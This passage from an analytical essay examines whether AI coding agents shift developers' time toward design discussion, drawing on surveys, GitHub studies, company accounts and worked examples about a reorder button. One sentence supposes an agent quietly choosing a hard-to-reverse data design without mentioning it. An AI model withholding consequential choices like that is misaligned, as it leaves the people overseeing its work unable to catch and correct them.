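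Economists also describe the remaining tasks as weak links. According to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tasks are weak links when σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is below 1, as it is in Demirer and colleagues' estimate of about 0.25 for software. If a task accounts for a share s of total cost, making it infinitely productive while leaving everything else unchanged multiplies output by

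(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

If coding is a third of the cost and σ is 0.25, the result is about 1.14, so free coding would raise output by only 14% as long as nobody moved to other work. The limit is even tighter in the reorder project, which needs fixed amounts of deciding and delivering. If a program manager did all the deciding and was already fully booked, saving the developer 9 hours wouldn't produce any more features unless the developer could take over some of the program manager's work.

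Jones and Tonetti apply the same formula to the whole economy. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so making all software tasks infinitely productive would raise GDP by only about 2% if σ is one half. But their model has a fixed set of tasks, and people would surely find new uses for free software. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that weak links will constrain growth less than Jones thinks, and expects much faster growth than the model predicts.

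*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives a more intuitive example. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as the computers people used in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix, a common step in statistics, almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which one. In a talk of the same name, Jones argues that weak links are scarce and therefore earn high returns. So companies have a reason to pay more for good decisions and to move people towards making them.

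Whether people spend more hours deciding depends on which step most limits the project. The reorder project needs 12 hours for delivery and 8 for deciding, so a manager could reasonably put the saved time into testing first.

### When rework is cheap

People discuss a design before coding partly to avoid building the wrong thing. When code takes less effort to write, building the wrong thing wastes less work, so the discussion is less valuable.

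Suppose a developer has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong approach alone, and a 20% chance after discussing it with colleagues. If a wrong choice leads to 40 hours of rework, the discussion saves 4 hours on average (10% of 40). A one-hour meeting of four people also takes up 4 hours of working time, so it saves nothing overall. If an agent cuts the rework to 4 hours, the discussion saves only 24 minutes on average, and the same four people would have to finish in less than six minutes for the meeting to save time.

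Building something may also be a better way to find the right answer than discussing it. Two developers could argue all morning about whether the reorder button should fill the customer's basket or place the order immediately, or they could have an agent build both versions, then watch five customers try them. If that cut the risk of a wrong choice to 5%, it would be cheaper and more effective than the meeting. They would still discuss the results, but could skip most of the guessing about what customers might do.

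Brooks also supports this side of the argument. He wrote that clients don't know exactly what they want and can't fully specify a modern program until they have tried some versions of it, so he recommended quick prototypes at a time when even a rough one took a lot of work. If deciding well always required trying things, then much of the discussion before coding may have been a poor substitute for prototypes that took too much work to build, and teams could drop it and make better decisions.

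Faster coding reduces the value of the discussion less when the mistake is noticed later. If the sales team rejects the reorder button before testing begins, the developer has to repeat only the coding, which used to take 10 hours and now takes one. If customers reject it after release, the developer has to repeat the delivering as well, so rework falls from 22 hours to 13. With the same risks as before, the discussion would then save 1.3 hours instead of 2.2, a 41% drop, compared with 90% for a mistake caught before testing.

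Prototypes also miss some mistakes. Brooks says they usually perform a program's main tasks but don't handle exceptions or invalid input. Five customers trying the reorder button would quickly notice if it was in the wrong place, but they probably wouldn't discover that the company ships everything twice if two people in the same office press it at once.

### Choices that are expensive to reverse

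An agent makes code easy to rewrite, but some mistakes have consequences that new code can't repair. Mistakes in data schemas, public interfaces and security are common examples.

A data schema sets out what information a program stores and how the pieces relate. Suppose a website looks up current prices when a customer opens an old invoice, instead of storing the prices at the time of sale. This works until the company raises its prices and every old invoice changes. An agent could correct the code within an hour, but it couldn't recover prices the database never stored. Somebody would have to find them in old emails and backups, repair the records and explain the problem to customers' accountants.

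A public interface lets other companies' programs use the software. For instance, customers' accounting programs might read each invoice's total from the website. If that total includes tax and the company later decides that it shouldn't, changing it would put wrong figures in the accounts of every customer that hadn't updated its program first. Agents could help with the updates too, but each customer would still have to hear about the change, test it and choose a time to switch. The company could instead run the old and new interfaces side by side, but then it would have to maintain both.

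Security mistakes can be even harder to undo. If anyone who guesses an invoice number can open the invoice, the fix may be a single line of code, but it won't retrieve invoices that a competitor has already downloaded.

The table uses the earlier risks of 30% without discussion and 20% with it. It assumes that coding the fix takes 40 hours by hand and 4 with an agent, and the figures for the rest of the repair are invented.

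| Wrong choice | Other repair work | Discussion saves, coding by hand | Discussion saves, coding by agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position of the reorder button | None | 4 hours | 0.4 hours |
| Prices not stored with the invoice | 60 hours | 10 hours | 6.4 hours |
| Total in the public interface includes tax | 200 hours, mostly by customers | 24 hours | 20.4 hours |

Agents make discussing the button almost worthless, but discussing the interface keeps 85% of its value. Hours of repair are the wrong measure for the security mistake, because the main harm is that a competitor has the invoices.

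Brooks thought the detailed requirements, including the interfaces to people, machines and other software, were the hardest part of the work to correct later. Agents have eased this problem much more for screens, which a team can change whenever it likes, than for interfaces that other companies' programs depend on. Nerdearla's *Code as the Source of Truth*, a summary of a conference talk, suggests that developers ask how large the "blast radius" would be if code were wrong, instead of whether the code is good. A team that did this would review a new button quickly and spend longer on a change to how it stores prices.

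People don't always notice when they are making a choice that will be hard to reverse. For example, an agent writing an invoice page might have it look up the current price instead of storing the price at the time of sale. This could seem like an ordinary coding detail, and the agent might not mention it. Someone has to read the plan closely enough to notice such choices, which also takes time. Teams can limit the damage by keeping backups or by releasing a change to a few customers first, but backups can't recover information that nobody stored.

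The effect on total time spent deciding therefore depends on how many of a team's choices are easy to reverse. Suppose easier rework cuts the time spent on reversible choices by four-fifths and leaves the rest unchanged. If 5 of the 8 hours of deciding were spent on reversible choices, deciding falls to 4 hours per project, and its share of project time drops from 27% to 24%. If only 3 hours were, deciding falls to 5.6 hours, but its share rises to 30%. In that second case, a developer who kept starting new projects would spend about 9 of every 30 hours deciding, up from 8.

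## Where does the time saved on coding go?

Engineers say AI has cut the time they spend writing code, but there is little sign that they have moved the saved time into design. The most direct evidence comes from Annie Vella's master's research at the University of Auckland, reported in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026). The study surveyed professional software engineers who already used AI tools, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025. The first survey had 158 usable responses and the second had 101, with 95 people answering both. Respondents to the first survey lived in 28 countries, though 41% of them were in New Zealand.

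### What the engineers reported

Each person rated how much more or less time they felt they spent on six tasks when using AI. A score of 1 meant much less time, 3 meant about the same and 5 meant much more. The table gives the average scores of the 88 people who took part both times.

| Task | October 2024 | April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code | 2.10 | 1.92 |
| Refactoring | 2.48 | 2.39 |
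| Testing | 2.52 | 2.77 |
| Debugging | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| Designing | 2.94 | 2.89 |
| Reviewing code | 2.93 | 3.16 |

By April 2025, 82% of respondents said they spent less time writing code and 2% said they spent more. Reviewing was the only task that averaged above 3, and only slightly. No single task changed by a statistically significant amount between the surveys, but the overall shift from creating software (designing, writing and refactoring) towards verifying it (reviewing, testing and debugging) was statistically significant.

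In Conffab's *The Middle Loop* (2026), an extract from a blog post about the research, Vella contrasts these results with the common assumption that saved time goes into design and architecture. Vella writes that engineers reported spending less time on nearly everything, including design. But the average design score of 2.89, from 88 answers, is within the margin of error of 3, so it's safer to conclude that design took about as long as before. The answers also varied more in the second survey, so some engineers may have been spending more time on design while others spent less.

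The survey question didn't specify whether it meant time per project or time per week. The developer building reorder buttons spends 8 hours deciding on each project and now finishes 1.43 projects in the time one used to take. They could truthfully answer "about the same" because each project still needs 8 hours, even though they now spend 43% more hours deciding each week. The survey is therefore better evidence against a rise in the time spent deciding per project than against a rise per week.

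How developers use the time saved on coding matters too. Suppose a developer at the office supplies company works 40 hours a week: 6 on design discussion, 14 on writing code, 12 on review, testing and release, and 8 on email and everything else. An agent then cuts the coding time to 4 hours.

| What the developer does with the 10 saved hours | Working week | Design discussion | Share of the week |
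| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before using the agent | 40 hours | 6 hours | 15% |
| Works less | 30 hours | 6 hours | 20% |
| Directs the agent and checks its code | 40 hours | 6 hours | 15% |
| Builds more features | 40 hours | 8.7 hours | 22% |
| Builds more features and works 4 extra hours in the evenings | 44 hours | 9.8 hours | 22% |
| Discusses each design for longer | 40 hours | 16 hours | 40% |

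If supervising the agent uses up all the saved time, design discussion doesn't grow by either measure.

### Work that fits none of the usual categories

In Vella and Blincoe's study, 69% of respondents felt they spent less time overall on the six tasks, but the study has no figures for how long they worked. Their written answers suggest that some of the time went to activities outside those tasks. Many now looked up information by asking AI instead of searching the web. They also described telling the AI what to do, judging the result and fixing its mistakes, which Vella and Blincoe call supervisory engineering work. One respondent said their job had become "Mostly reading the code and directing AI on the right way".

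Directing an agent overlaps with design discussion. Working out with the agent how to handle discontinued products is design discussion, however the developer classifies it in a survey, but rephrasing an instruction that the agent misunderstood doesn't settle any design question. Some respondents said they now did more design or higher-level thinking, but Vella and Blincoe found that they were mostly describing supervision. The survey can't show how much of that supervision involved design choices.

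Vella also has an explanation for why saved time might not go into design. *The Specialisation Trap* (Vella, 2026), a conference talk, argues that companies have spent decades giving parts of the engineer's job to specialists. Product owners deal with customers and write the requirements, architects design the system, and quality engineers test it, which leaves many software engineers mainly writing code. At the office supplies company, a developer who saves 10 hours may have no say in what happens to discontinued products, because the program manager has always settled that with the sales team.

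This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. A good test would compare engineers with narrow jobs against those who also talk to customers and design systems. Vella and Blincoe's first survey included 24 managers and architects, and the researchers judged the sample too small for comparisons between groups.

Some evidence suggests that senior engineers see things differently. Appiah (2026) interviewed 12 of them between May and August 2025 for *Developer Productivity in the Age of Generative AI*, and they described their focus moving from implementation to strategy. Senior engineers tend to have broader jobs, so this fits Vella's explanation. But a person can focus on strategy without spending more hours on it, and 12 interviews can't show how common the change is.

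Both studies are also old by the standards of this technology. In April 2025, the most popular tools among Vella and Blincoe's respondents were still GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, each used by 58%, and many used them to complete lines of code or answer questions. The software writer Martin Fowler points out in *Fragments* (2026) that the data end before models became much better at programming, but he suspects the improvement has accelerated the move to supervision. He may well be right about 2025 and early 2026, but agents that can finish a day's work alone need less correcting per line, so the time people spend supervising could also start to fall.

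### Checking what the agent wrote

Records of real sessions show how often people correct agents, but not how long the corrections take. *SWE-chat* covers nearly 18,000 sessions by open-source developers who agreed to have their work with agents recorded. In the September 2026 version, 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the developers' commits, compared with 44% in the April version. People deleted about 30% of the agents' code before committing, and the agents rewrote most of the remaining code that wasn't committed.

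The two versions describe different groups of people, because the number of projects in the data more than tripled and a smaller proportion of the sessions used Claude Code. The increase from 44% to 59% might therefore reflect this change as well as any improvement in the agents. Both versions leave out sessions where the developer gave up and committed nothing, which makes the agents look more efficient than they were.

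The time spent on the deleted 30% can still be useful. If a developer has the agent build both versions of the reorder button and deletes the one that customers like less, the company has settled a design question. Deleting code also takes only a moment, whereas deciding to keep it can take an hour of careful reading.

In Claude Code sessions, people interrupted the agent or pushed back on what it had done in about half of all turns, while Claude stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. The pushback could be a report that something was broken, a rejection, or a correction that supplied missing information. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, people interrupted just as the agent had finished a plan and was about to start work, although presenting a finished plan made up only 0.1% of all the agents' actions. So people do use plans as a chance to change direction, but this is a small part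 of the work because they interrupted in fewer than one turn in twenty.

The researchers couldn't measure how long people spent reading. When they calculated session length, they left out any gap of more than two minutes in which neither the person nor the agent did anything. If a developer spent ten minutes reading an agent's changes without typing, those ten minutes wouldn't count.

Colleagues often have to check the code as well. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected developers' opinions on how agents are changing code review from blog posts and Reddit threads. Some writers said review had become the bottleneck, while others wanted AI to do the reviewing. The researchers used 3,100 of these documents to build a theory of how the different claims fit together. They propose that whether agents make review better or worse depends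 on the team's expertise and how it organises review. Because the theory is based on what people chose to write online, it still needs testing and doesn't measure anyone's workload.

The same researchers found that in public GitHub projects in mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 the figure had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for pull requests written by people. For every 100 merged pull requests from agents, people were therefore reviewing about 86 instead of fewer than 50, an increase of at least 72% before counting any growth in the number of pull requests.

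This doesn't necessarily mean that colleagues spent 72% more time reviewing. Agents' pull requests got less discussion than people's, even per line of code, and in 40% of cases the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent. Independent review looks more common for agents' work than for people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less common otherwise. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study in which individual reviewers became less careful with agents' work over time.

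AI tools can lead developers to code less and review more of other people's work, even if they don't use the tools much themselves. This seems to have happened to core developers in a study of open-source projects by Xu and others, which Vella and Blincoe describe. After Copilot came out, the core developers reviewed 6.5% more code, while their output of original code fell by 19%. Most of the overall rise in productivity came from less experienced developers.

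### Repairs after merging

Some of the time saved on coding goes into repairs months later. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and recorded when each line was next changed or removed. Developers changed lines written by agents about as often as lines written by people overall, but changed agents' lines to correct problems at a 49% higher rate. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

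The difference is larger for a team that also writes more code. Within six months, bug fixes will alter about 270 lines if people write 10,000, and about 800 if agents write 20,000 instead. Agents made nearly half of the fixes to their own code in these projects, so people would have to fix a little over 400 lines, about 50% more than before. Fixing a bug may be quicker with an agent's help, so the time spent on repairs could rise by less than 50%, or not at all.

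Xia and Miller found that agents' code needed more upkeep, relative to people's code, in projects that merged more changes without review. Each extra 10 percentage points of unreviewed changes went with about 6% more upkeep for agents' code, again relative to people's. Teams that skip reviews may be careless in other ways, so the lack of review may not be the whole cause. The comparison probably understates the difference between agents and people, because some of the code they attributed to people would have been written with AI that left no trace.

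Repairs can also include design discussion that nobody records as design. Suppose two people in the same office press the reorder button and the company ships everything twice. The developer would log the work as a bug fix, but would first have to ask the sales team whether the program should block the second order or just show a warning. A team that rushed this decision at the start would still end up discussing it later, as part of the bug fix.

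### More tasks and longer days

People can also use the saved time to take on more work, or end up working longer hours. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, reported this in the *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. Ye spent eight months observing employees at a 200-person American technology company and interviewed more than 40 people from different departments.

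In an interview with Laura Counts, of the university's Haas School of Business, Ye described three changes. People took on tasks that somebody else would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so they had fewer breaks in the working day. And they did several things at once, such as running an agent in the background during a meeting. Nobody had told them to work this way. Many found it exciting at the time but felt busier and more stretched when they looked back.

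Months of observation in an office can reveal habits that a survey would miss, such as prompting over lunch. But this was one company, with no comparison group, and the published account doesn't include how many hours anyone worked before or after. It also doesn't separate work that involves some design, such as asking an agent to try an idea for a better reorder button, from other work, such as asking it to fix a failing test.

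Multitudes, a New Zealand company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, followed more than 500 developers as part of a 15-month project that also included surveys and interviews, according to Tech Waka Podcast's *27% More Productive or Just Working Weekends?*. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports that after their companies introduced AI, engineers merged 27.2% more pull requests, and made 19.6% more commits outside their normal hours.

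The second figure could reflect higher output rather than longer working days. Suppose a developer used to make 100 commits a month, 10 of them in the evening. If AI raised the developer's total commits by 27%, the same increase as for merged pull requests, there would be about 127, and evening commits would have risen to about 12. The evening share would have fallen slightly, from 10% to 9.4%. The developer might have worked the same evenings and produced more in them. An agent could also have finished some of the evening commits while its user wasn't working.

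Multitudes' chief executive, Lauren Peate, believes people really were working longer, because they said in interviews that they felt pressure to get more done. The interviews are better evidence of longer hours than the commits. Scientific American notes that the report doesn't prove AI caused either change, and the pressure could also have come from layoffs that left fewer people to do the work.

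Developers don't seem to have used the saved time to shift their work towards new features. In a report for the second quarter, DX found that developers said they were saving more than six hours a week on average, but the way they divided their time between new features and maintenance had hardly changed over four quarters. This measure wouldn't show whether they were doing more of both or spending the saved time on checking and repairs. An earlier study, summarised by MIT Sloan, found that people who gained access to Copilot did 12.4% more coding, so some of the saved time may have gone into more coding.

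### How people misjudge their own time

Much of this evidence depends on people estimating how AI has changed their working time, which is very hard to do. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, even though they had just finished the tasks. Vella and Blincoe asked people to compare their current work with how it would have been without AI, which for some meant remembering a job from a year or more ago.

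DX's figures show how unreliable such estimates can be. In its first-quarter report, people who used AI every day said it saved them 4.72 hours a week, while people with no recorded AI use said it saved them 3.34. If the people with no recorded use didn't use AI, most of the savings daily users reported may be imaginary too. DX suggests they were using AI tools their companies couldn't see, in which case the self-reports could be accurate but the usage records would be wrong.

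The people who answer can also skew the results. Vella and Blincoe surveyed only people who were still using AI, so the 84% who said it had improved their productivity don't include anyone who tried it and gave up. About 40% of those who answered the first survey didn't complete the second, and people disillusioned with AI may have been less likely to return. Anthropic's staff, who reported their own time savings, were also judging their employer's product.

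Agents make time harder to report because one person can do two things at once, as some developers did in METR's later trial. If an agent spends 40 minutes writing the reorder button while the developer reviews a colleague's code, one developer might report 40 minutes on the button, another none, and another something in between.

People also use words like "design" differently. Vella and Blincoe gave respondents the names of the six tasks without definitions. One engineer might count an hour spent revising an agent's plan as designing, while another might count it as writing code because it happened in the code editor.

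### What a better measurement would record

No known time-use survey, calendar study or activity log from 2025 or 2026 tracks design discussion separately from review and other meetings as teams adopt agents. Vella and Blincoe's survey comes closest, but it asked for impressions rather than hours, and its category of "designing" includes thinking alone. So nobody has properly tested whether design discussion takes up a larger share of working time or more hours in total.

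Neither calendars nor computer logs would be enough. This is how they might record an invented afternoon for the developer building the reorder button:

| Time | What the developer does | Calendar | Computer log | What a researcher needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1:00–1:30 | Agrees with the sales team what to do about discontinued products | Meeting | Nothing | Design discussion with people |
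| 1:30–1:50 | Works out with the agent how to find a replacement product | Nothing | Code editor in use | Design discussion with an agent |
| 1:50–2:30 | Reviews a colleague's change while the agent writes code | Nothing | Web browser in use | Review, with an agent running |
| 2:30–3:00 | Reads the agent's code | Nothing | Code editor in use, or a gap | Checking an agent's work |

The developer spent 50 minutes on design discussion, 30 in a meeting with the sales team and 20 with the agent on replacement products. The calendar shows the meeting but not its topic, and nothing in the log is marked as design discussion. Transcripts of the developer's sessions with the agent would capture only the 20 minutes on replacement products.

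Researchers could use a short diary to measure how people spend their working time. At a few random moments each day, including evenings, an app could ask people what they were doing, whether they were doing it with a colleague or an agent, and whether they were deciding what to build or how to build it. People would have to remember only the last few minutes. With enough answers, researchers could estimate the share of time each activity takes, and multiply it by total working hours to get the hours spent on it.

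The diary should include developers, program managers, architects and anyone else who takes part in decisions. Suppose a developer's design discussion rises from 6 hours a week to 8 because the program manager has handed over some decisions, and the program manager's falls from 12 to 10. A study that covered only developers would show a one-third increase, although the team still spends 18 hours on design discussion. Researchers would also need to record how many features the team finished and roughly how big they were, to tell whether the team discussed each feature for longer or just built more.

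Researchers would need a comparison group to find out whether agents caused any change. *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2025) combined a randomised trial of AI coding tools at Microsoft with a three-week diary, but focused mainly on what developers believed about the tools. METR found that many developers would now refuse to work without AI, so a new trial would probably have to compare different ways of using it. A company could randomly choose which teams get asynchronous agents first, while the rest continue with agents they supervise. Everyone would keep the diary for a few weeks before the change and several months after it.

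## How do discussion and roles within teams change?

So far, little evidence supports the third version of the claim, that people talk more with each other about design. Developers in several studies report asking colleagues fewer questions, and studies of open-source projects have conflicting results on whether people discuss each change more or less. The main evidence for more talk is about deciding what to build, and it comes largely from one team's account.

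### Questions that used to go to colleagues

Anthropic staff now go to Claude first with questions they once asked each other. In Anthropic's August 2025 interviews, one employee said they asked far more questions than before, but that 80–90% went to Claude. At that rate, colleagues would get as many questions as before only if the employee's total had risen five- to tenfold. Another employee relied on their team 80% less, but still went to them for the remaining 20%, which they considered crucial.

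About half of those interviewed said that collaboration in their team hadn't changed. One engineer said they still met people, shared context and chose directions. Others said they worked with Claude far more than with any colleague. Both kinds of answer could come from the same team. If a developer stops asking a colleague quick questions every day but still attends a weekly planning meeting, they could reasonably report that collaboration is unchanged, or that they hardly talk to anyone.

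*A Preliminary Study on the Impact of AI* (Ribeiro, Gama and Jackson, 2026) found a similar shift in interviews with 13 software professionals at four companies in February 2026. An intern now asked AI for advice instead of colleagues, and worked mostly alone as a result. The leader of a testing team saw only one or two people taking part in discussions. But people also used AI as part of some discussions. One engineer described colleagues talking over a problem until somebody opened ChatGPT so that they could see its answer together.

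Talking to an agent doesn't always replace talking to a colleague. Huang and colleagues found that some experienced developers used agents to clarify their own thinking. One treated the agent as a "rubber ducky", a reference to programmers' habit of explaining a problem aloud to a toy duck to find the mistake. Without the agent, this developer would have talked the problem through alone.

A survey from August 2026 seems to contradict the interviews. In *When AI Joins the Team!*, Annunziata, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) asked 152 software professionals about their use of AI and their dealings with colleagues, then modelled how the answers were related. Respondents who were more discerning users of AI, meaning they knew which tasks to give it and where their own knowledge was better, consulted colleagues about their expertise more often. A respondent one standard deviation higher on discerning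 use was about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on consultation. Using AI for coordination was associated with fewer communication problems, but not with more or less frequent interaction.

Some respondents, however, described less talk in their written comments. One wrote that "most of us reach for the AI first before a teammate". Others said they had to communicate more to coordinate their work. Annunziata and colleagues point out that only a minority reported less talk, and that one person's experience can differ from the pattern across the sample.

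A simpler explanation is that the model doesn't test whether AI reduced talk. Everyone in the sample used AI at least about half the time, so the model compares more discerning users with less discerning ones. If AI had halved the number of questions everyone asked their colleagues, discerning users could still ask more than less discerning ones, and the model would give the same result. The link between discernment and consultation is also weak. It accounts for about 6% of the variation in how often people consulted colleagues, and the three survey items that measured consultation didn't agree closely with each other. The comments are therefore better evidence of change over time, although they are only impressions.

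### Comments, issues and pull requests

Open-source projects hold much of their discussion in public, so researchers can count it. Two large studies of GitHub Copilot counted it when Copilot was still an autocomplete tool, and got opposite results.

GitHub gave free Copilot access to people who maintained popular projects, which it identified using a private ranking with a cut-off. Because projects just above and just below the cut-off should be much alike, *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024) compares their maintainers from July 2022 to July 2024. Among those with free access, coding rose by 5.4 percentage points as a share of activity on GitHub, and project management fell by 10 points. They also worked in projects with 17 fewer collaborators, compared with a baseline of 22.

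Project management in this study included opening, assigning and closing issues, planning the project and reviewing pull requests, but not comments, which contain most of the discussion. The drop is therefore only indirect evidence about how much people discussed design. The researchers mention that developers with free access also seemed to comment substantially less, but give no figure. The measure is also a share of recorded actions rather than hours, so an hour-long review could count the same as closing an issue.

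The 10-point drop in the average share of project management is hard to explain, because free access raised the proportion of developers who ever used Copilot by only about 6 percentage points. Even if every extra user had switched from doing only project management to doing none, the average share would have fallen by only about 6 points. Teammates who also had Copilot or gaps in the usage records could explain some of the difference, but the projects on either side of the cut-off may also have differed in some other way. Both effects were largest in the first year and had shrunk by the end of the second.

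Song, Agarwal and Wen (2024), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, studied whole projects from January 2021 to December 2022. In projects that used Copilot, comments per merged pull request rose by 6.5%, mostly because each person commented more (5.9%). The number of people commenting rose by only 1.7%. Discussions covered a wider range of topics and went through more rounds, and pull requests took 8% longer to merge. The number of merged pull requests also rose by 5.9%, so a project with both average increases would have had about 13% more comments in total.

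Some of the extra discussion may have come from people writing code for projects they didn't know well. Discussion increased more for occasional contributors than for core developers, and more of the comments on occasional contributors' work were about clarifying the project's context. Copilot may have made it easier to write a change without making it much easier to learn how the project worked.

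Both studies could be partly right, because total discussion can rise when a project attracts more contributors, even if its maintainers comment less. But the studies also disagree about review. Song and colleagues found that core developers completed more reviews, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that maintainers with free access reviewed fewer pull requests. The projects in Song and colleagues' study chose to use Copilot, perhaps because they were getting busier. The cut-off in Hoffmann and colleagues' study largely avoids that problem, but so few extra people used Copilot that its results aren't conclusive either.

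Some extra communication doesn't help a team settle a design. According to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), in January 2026 the open-source project cURL stopped paying people to report security bugs, after low-quality reports written with AI had taken up a lot of the maintainers' attention and revealed few real problems. A count of messages would have shown these reports as a rise in discussion.

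There is less evidence from the period since coding agents came into use. In *From Conversation to Contribution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared activity in 608 projects before and after each project's first saved conversation between a developer and Cursor, Copilot or Claude Code. The conversations dated from September 2024 to March 2026. Comments per issue or pull request rose from 1.4 to 2.0, but the change wasn't statistically significant. Issues fell from about 30% to 19% of the issues and pull requests that people opened.

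Many teams use issues to agree on requirements, so developers may have been settling more requirements in private chats with AI. Fang and colleagues worry that if this happens, other people on a project won't be able to find the reasons for its design. But at least half of these projects had no more than one active contributor, who may have had nobody to discuss anything with. The projects are therefore a poor guide to what happens in a team of ten.

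| Study | Tools and period | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Copilot autocomplete, 2022–24 | Project management as a share of a maintainer's activity | Down 10 percentage points |
| Song and colleagues | Copilot autocomplete, 2021–22 | Comments per merged pull request | Up 6.5% |
| Fang and colleagues | Chat assistants and agents, 2024–26 | Comments per issue or pull request | From 1.4 to 2.0, not significant |
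| Annunziata and colleagues | AI tools in general, 2026 | How often people consult colleagues | Higher among more discerning users |

No comparable study counts meetings, private messages or design documents about what to build. Even if one did, the results could mislead, because teams move their discussions from one place to another. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) describes how the Claude Code team replaced many of its design documents with prototypes and discussions in pull requests. Even if the team discussed design as much as before, a count of its documents would show discussion falling, and a count of its pull request comments might show it rising.

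### Agreeing on what to build

Yahoo Finance's account best supports the idea that design discussion grows as coding is automated. In *AI and the ‘skinny hamburger, fat bun’ problem*, Lichtenberg (2026) interviewed the company's product chief, George Leimer, about AlphaSpace, a new investing product. The team talks until everyone is confident about what they want to build, and only then sets the agents to work. Planning, building and reviewing the results used to take two weeks. Now the team plans in the morning, releases by the end of the day and reviews the results at night. It added more than 100 features in about two months.

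Planning more often doesn't necessarily mean spending more time on it. If the team used to plan for four hours at the start of each two-week cycle, ten daily talks would take more time only if they averaged more than 24 minutes. Leimer gives no durations, but says that people used to spend a lot of time deciding because engineers' time was so precious, which suggests that the team may now spend less time planning each feature.

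Leimer says the team still needs to talk because it can now build almost anything, including things nobody needs. This makes sense even if coding takes no time, because somebody still has to review each feature, check it for security risks and release it. Leimer considers this delivery work the main bottleneck, so an unnecessary feature could delay a useful one. However, this is one executive's description of a product the company is promoting, and there are no figures for how much the team talked before.

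The Claude Code team responded to faster coding by planning less in advance. Fiona Fung, who directs its engineering, says the team once wrote a six-month plan that was out of date by the third month. It now holds few product reviews and instead builds prototypes, has many people inside the company use them, and acts on their feedback. This may work especially well for a coding tool because the team's colleagues are typical users. A team making hospital software couldn't rely on its colleagues to test prototypes in the same way.

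These accounts could be compatible if agents take over routine questions while people keep discussing choices of direction. For example, a developer at the office supplies company might ask how the program sends emails, which an agent can find out from the code. If the developer asks whether customers should be able to return opened printer ink, sales, finance and the warehouse have to agree on a policy. An agent can set out the options and recommend one, but it can't commit those people to accepting it.

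The interviews give this view some support. Anthropic's staff said Claude handled routine questions, while colleagues handled those that were more strategic or needed more context. Ribeiro and colleagues summarise a study by Salomon and others in which developers similarly asked AI first and went to colleagues for complex decisions and context-dependent help. One respondent to the survey by Annunziata and colleagues said the questions that still came up were more specific because AI dealt with the general ones.

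None of this shows that people talk more about direction than they used to. If an agent handles most of a developer's routine questions, direction makes up a larger share of the remaining conversation, even if the time spent on it doesn't increase. The developer might well feel that work has become mostly design discussion.

Agents are also taking on more than routine questions. Anthropic's staff discuss ideas with Claude, and the Claude Code team asks Claude for the context behind past decisions before looking for the person who made them. In the survey by Ververs and colleagues, nearly half of agent users would give the agent at least an equal part in developing and criticising a plan. The claim that agents take on only routine questions is true by definition if "routine" means whatever an agent can answer. A fairer test would be to sort a team's questions in advance by whether an answer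 already existed, then record whether people took each one to an agent or a colleague.

Losing routine questions could even reduce discussion of direction. If the developer asks a colleague how the program sends emails, the colleague might ask what the email is for and mention that customers complained about a similar one last year. That could start a useful argument about whether to send the email at all. An agent might answer the question without knowing about the complaints. Ribeiro and colleagues make a similar point about creativity, citing earlier research which found that new solutions often came when people asked for help or explained a problem to each other.

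### When designers and product managers can build

At Yahoo, some designers now build working software themselves. Lichtenberg describes how Nick Lockington, a product designer, had an AI model generate the structured logic for new features. An engineer later said that Lockington had in effect created a working API (an interface through which programs exchange data) without the usual engineering stage. Another designer contributed so much code that colleagues used the title "design engineer". They also called an engineer with a good eye for usability an "engineering designer".

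Similarly, product managers on the Claude Code team now write a lot of code, and some engineers take on design and written content. Yahoo's leaders say that roles now depend more on which decisions a person is responsible for than on what they can make. Designers still have the final say on how a feature looks and how people will use it, while engineers still decide on architecture and safety.

When one person can do several jobs, the team has fewer handovers to discuss. Suppose a designer at the office supplies company wants a page where customers can request returns. Without an agent, the designer would draw the page, explain it to a developer, answer the developer's questions and check the result. With an agent, the designer could build the page alone and skip most of those conversations. Some would still happen during review, but they would be about a finished page instead of a drawing.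 For example, the developer might notice that anyone at the customer's company can redirect the refund to a different bank account.

People also have to agree on who decides what. Lockington said engineers and designers might ask why someone else was doing their job, and credited a Yahoo vice president with making the team comfortable enough to get past this. These conversations may be necessary, but they settle roles rather than the software's design.

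Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain and the education company Coursera, expects product management to become the bottleneck. In a 2025 talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator, Ng argued that engineers were speeding up much faster than the people who decide what to build and gather users' reactions. A typical team had one product manager for every four to seven engineers, but one of Ng's teams had just proposed two product managers for every engineer. Ng wasn't sure this was a good idea, but saw it as a sign of where the ratio was heading.

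Suppose one product manager used to make enough decisions to keep five engineers busy. The proposed two product managers per engineer would then be needed only if engineers got ten times as much done and product managers got no faster. The company studies so far have found nothing close to that. Microsoft's engineers merged about 24% more pull requests, and Chen and Stratton ruled out a rise of more than 12% in finished issues. Agents have improved since then, but a tenfold increase in finished work would also require far more review and testing.

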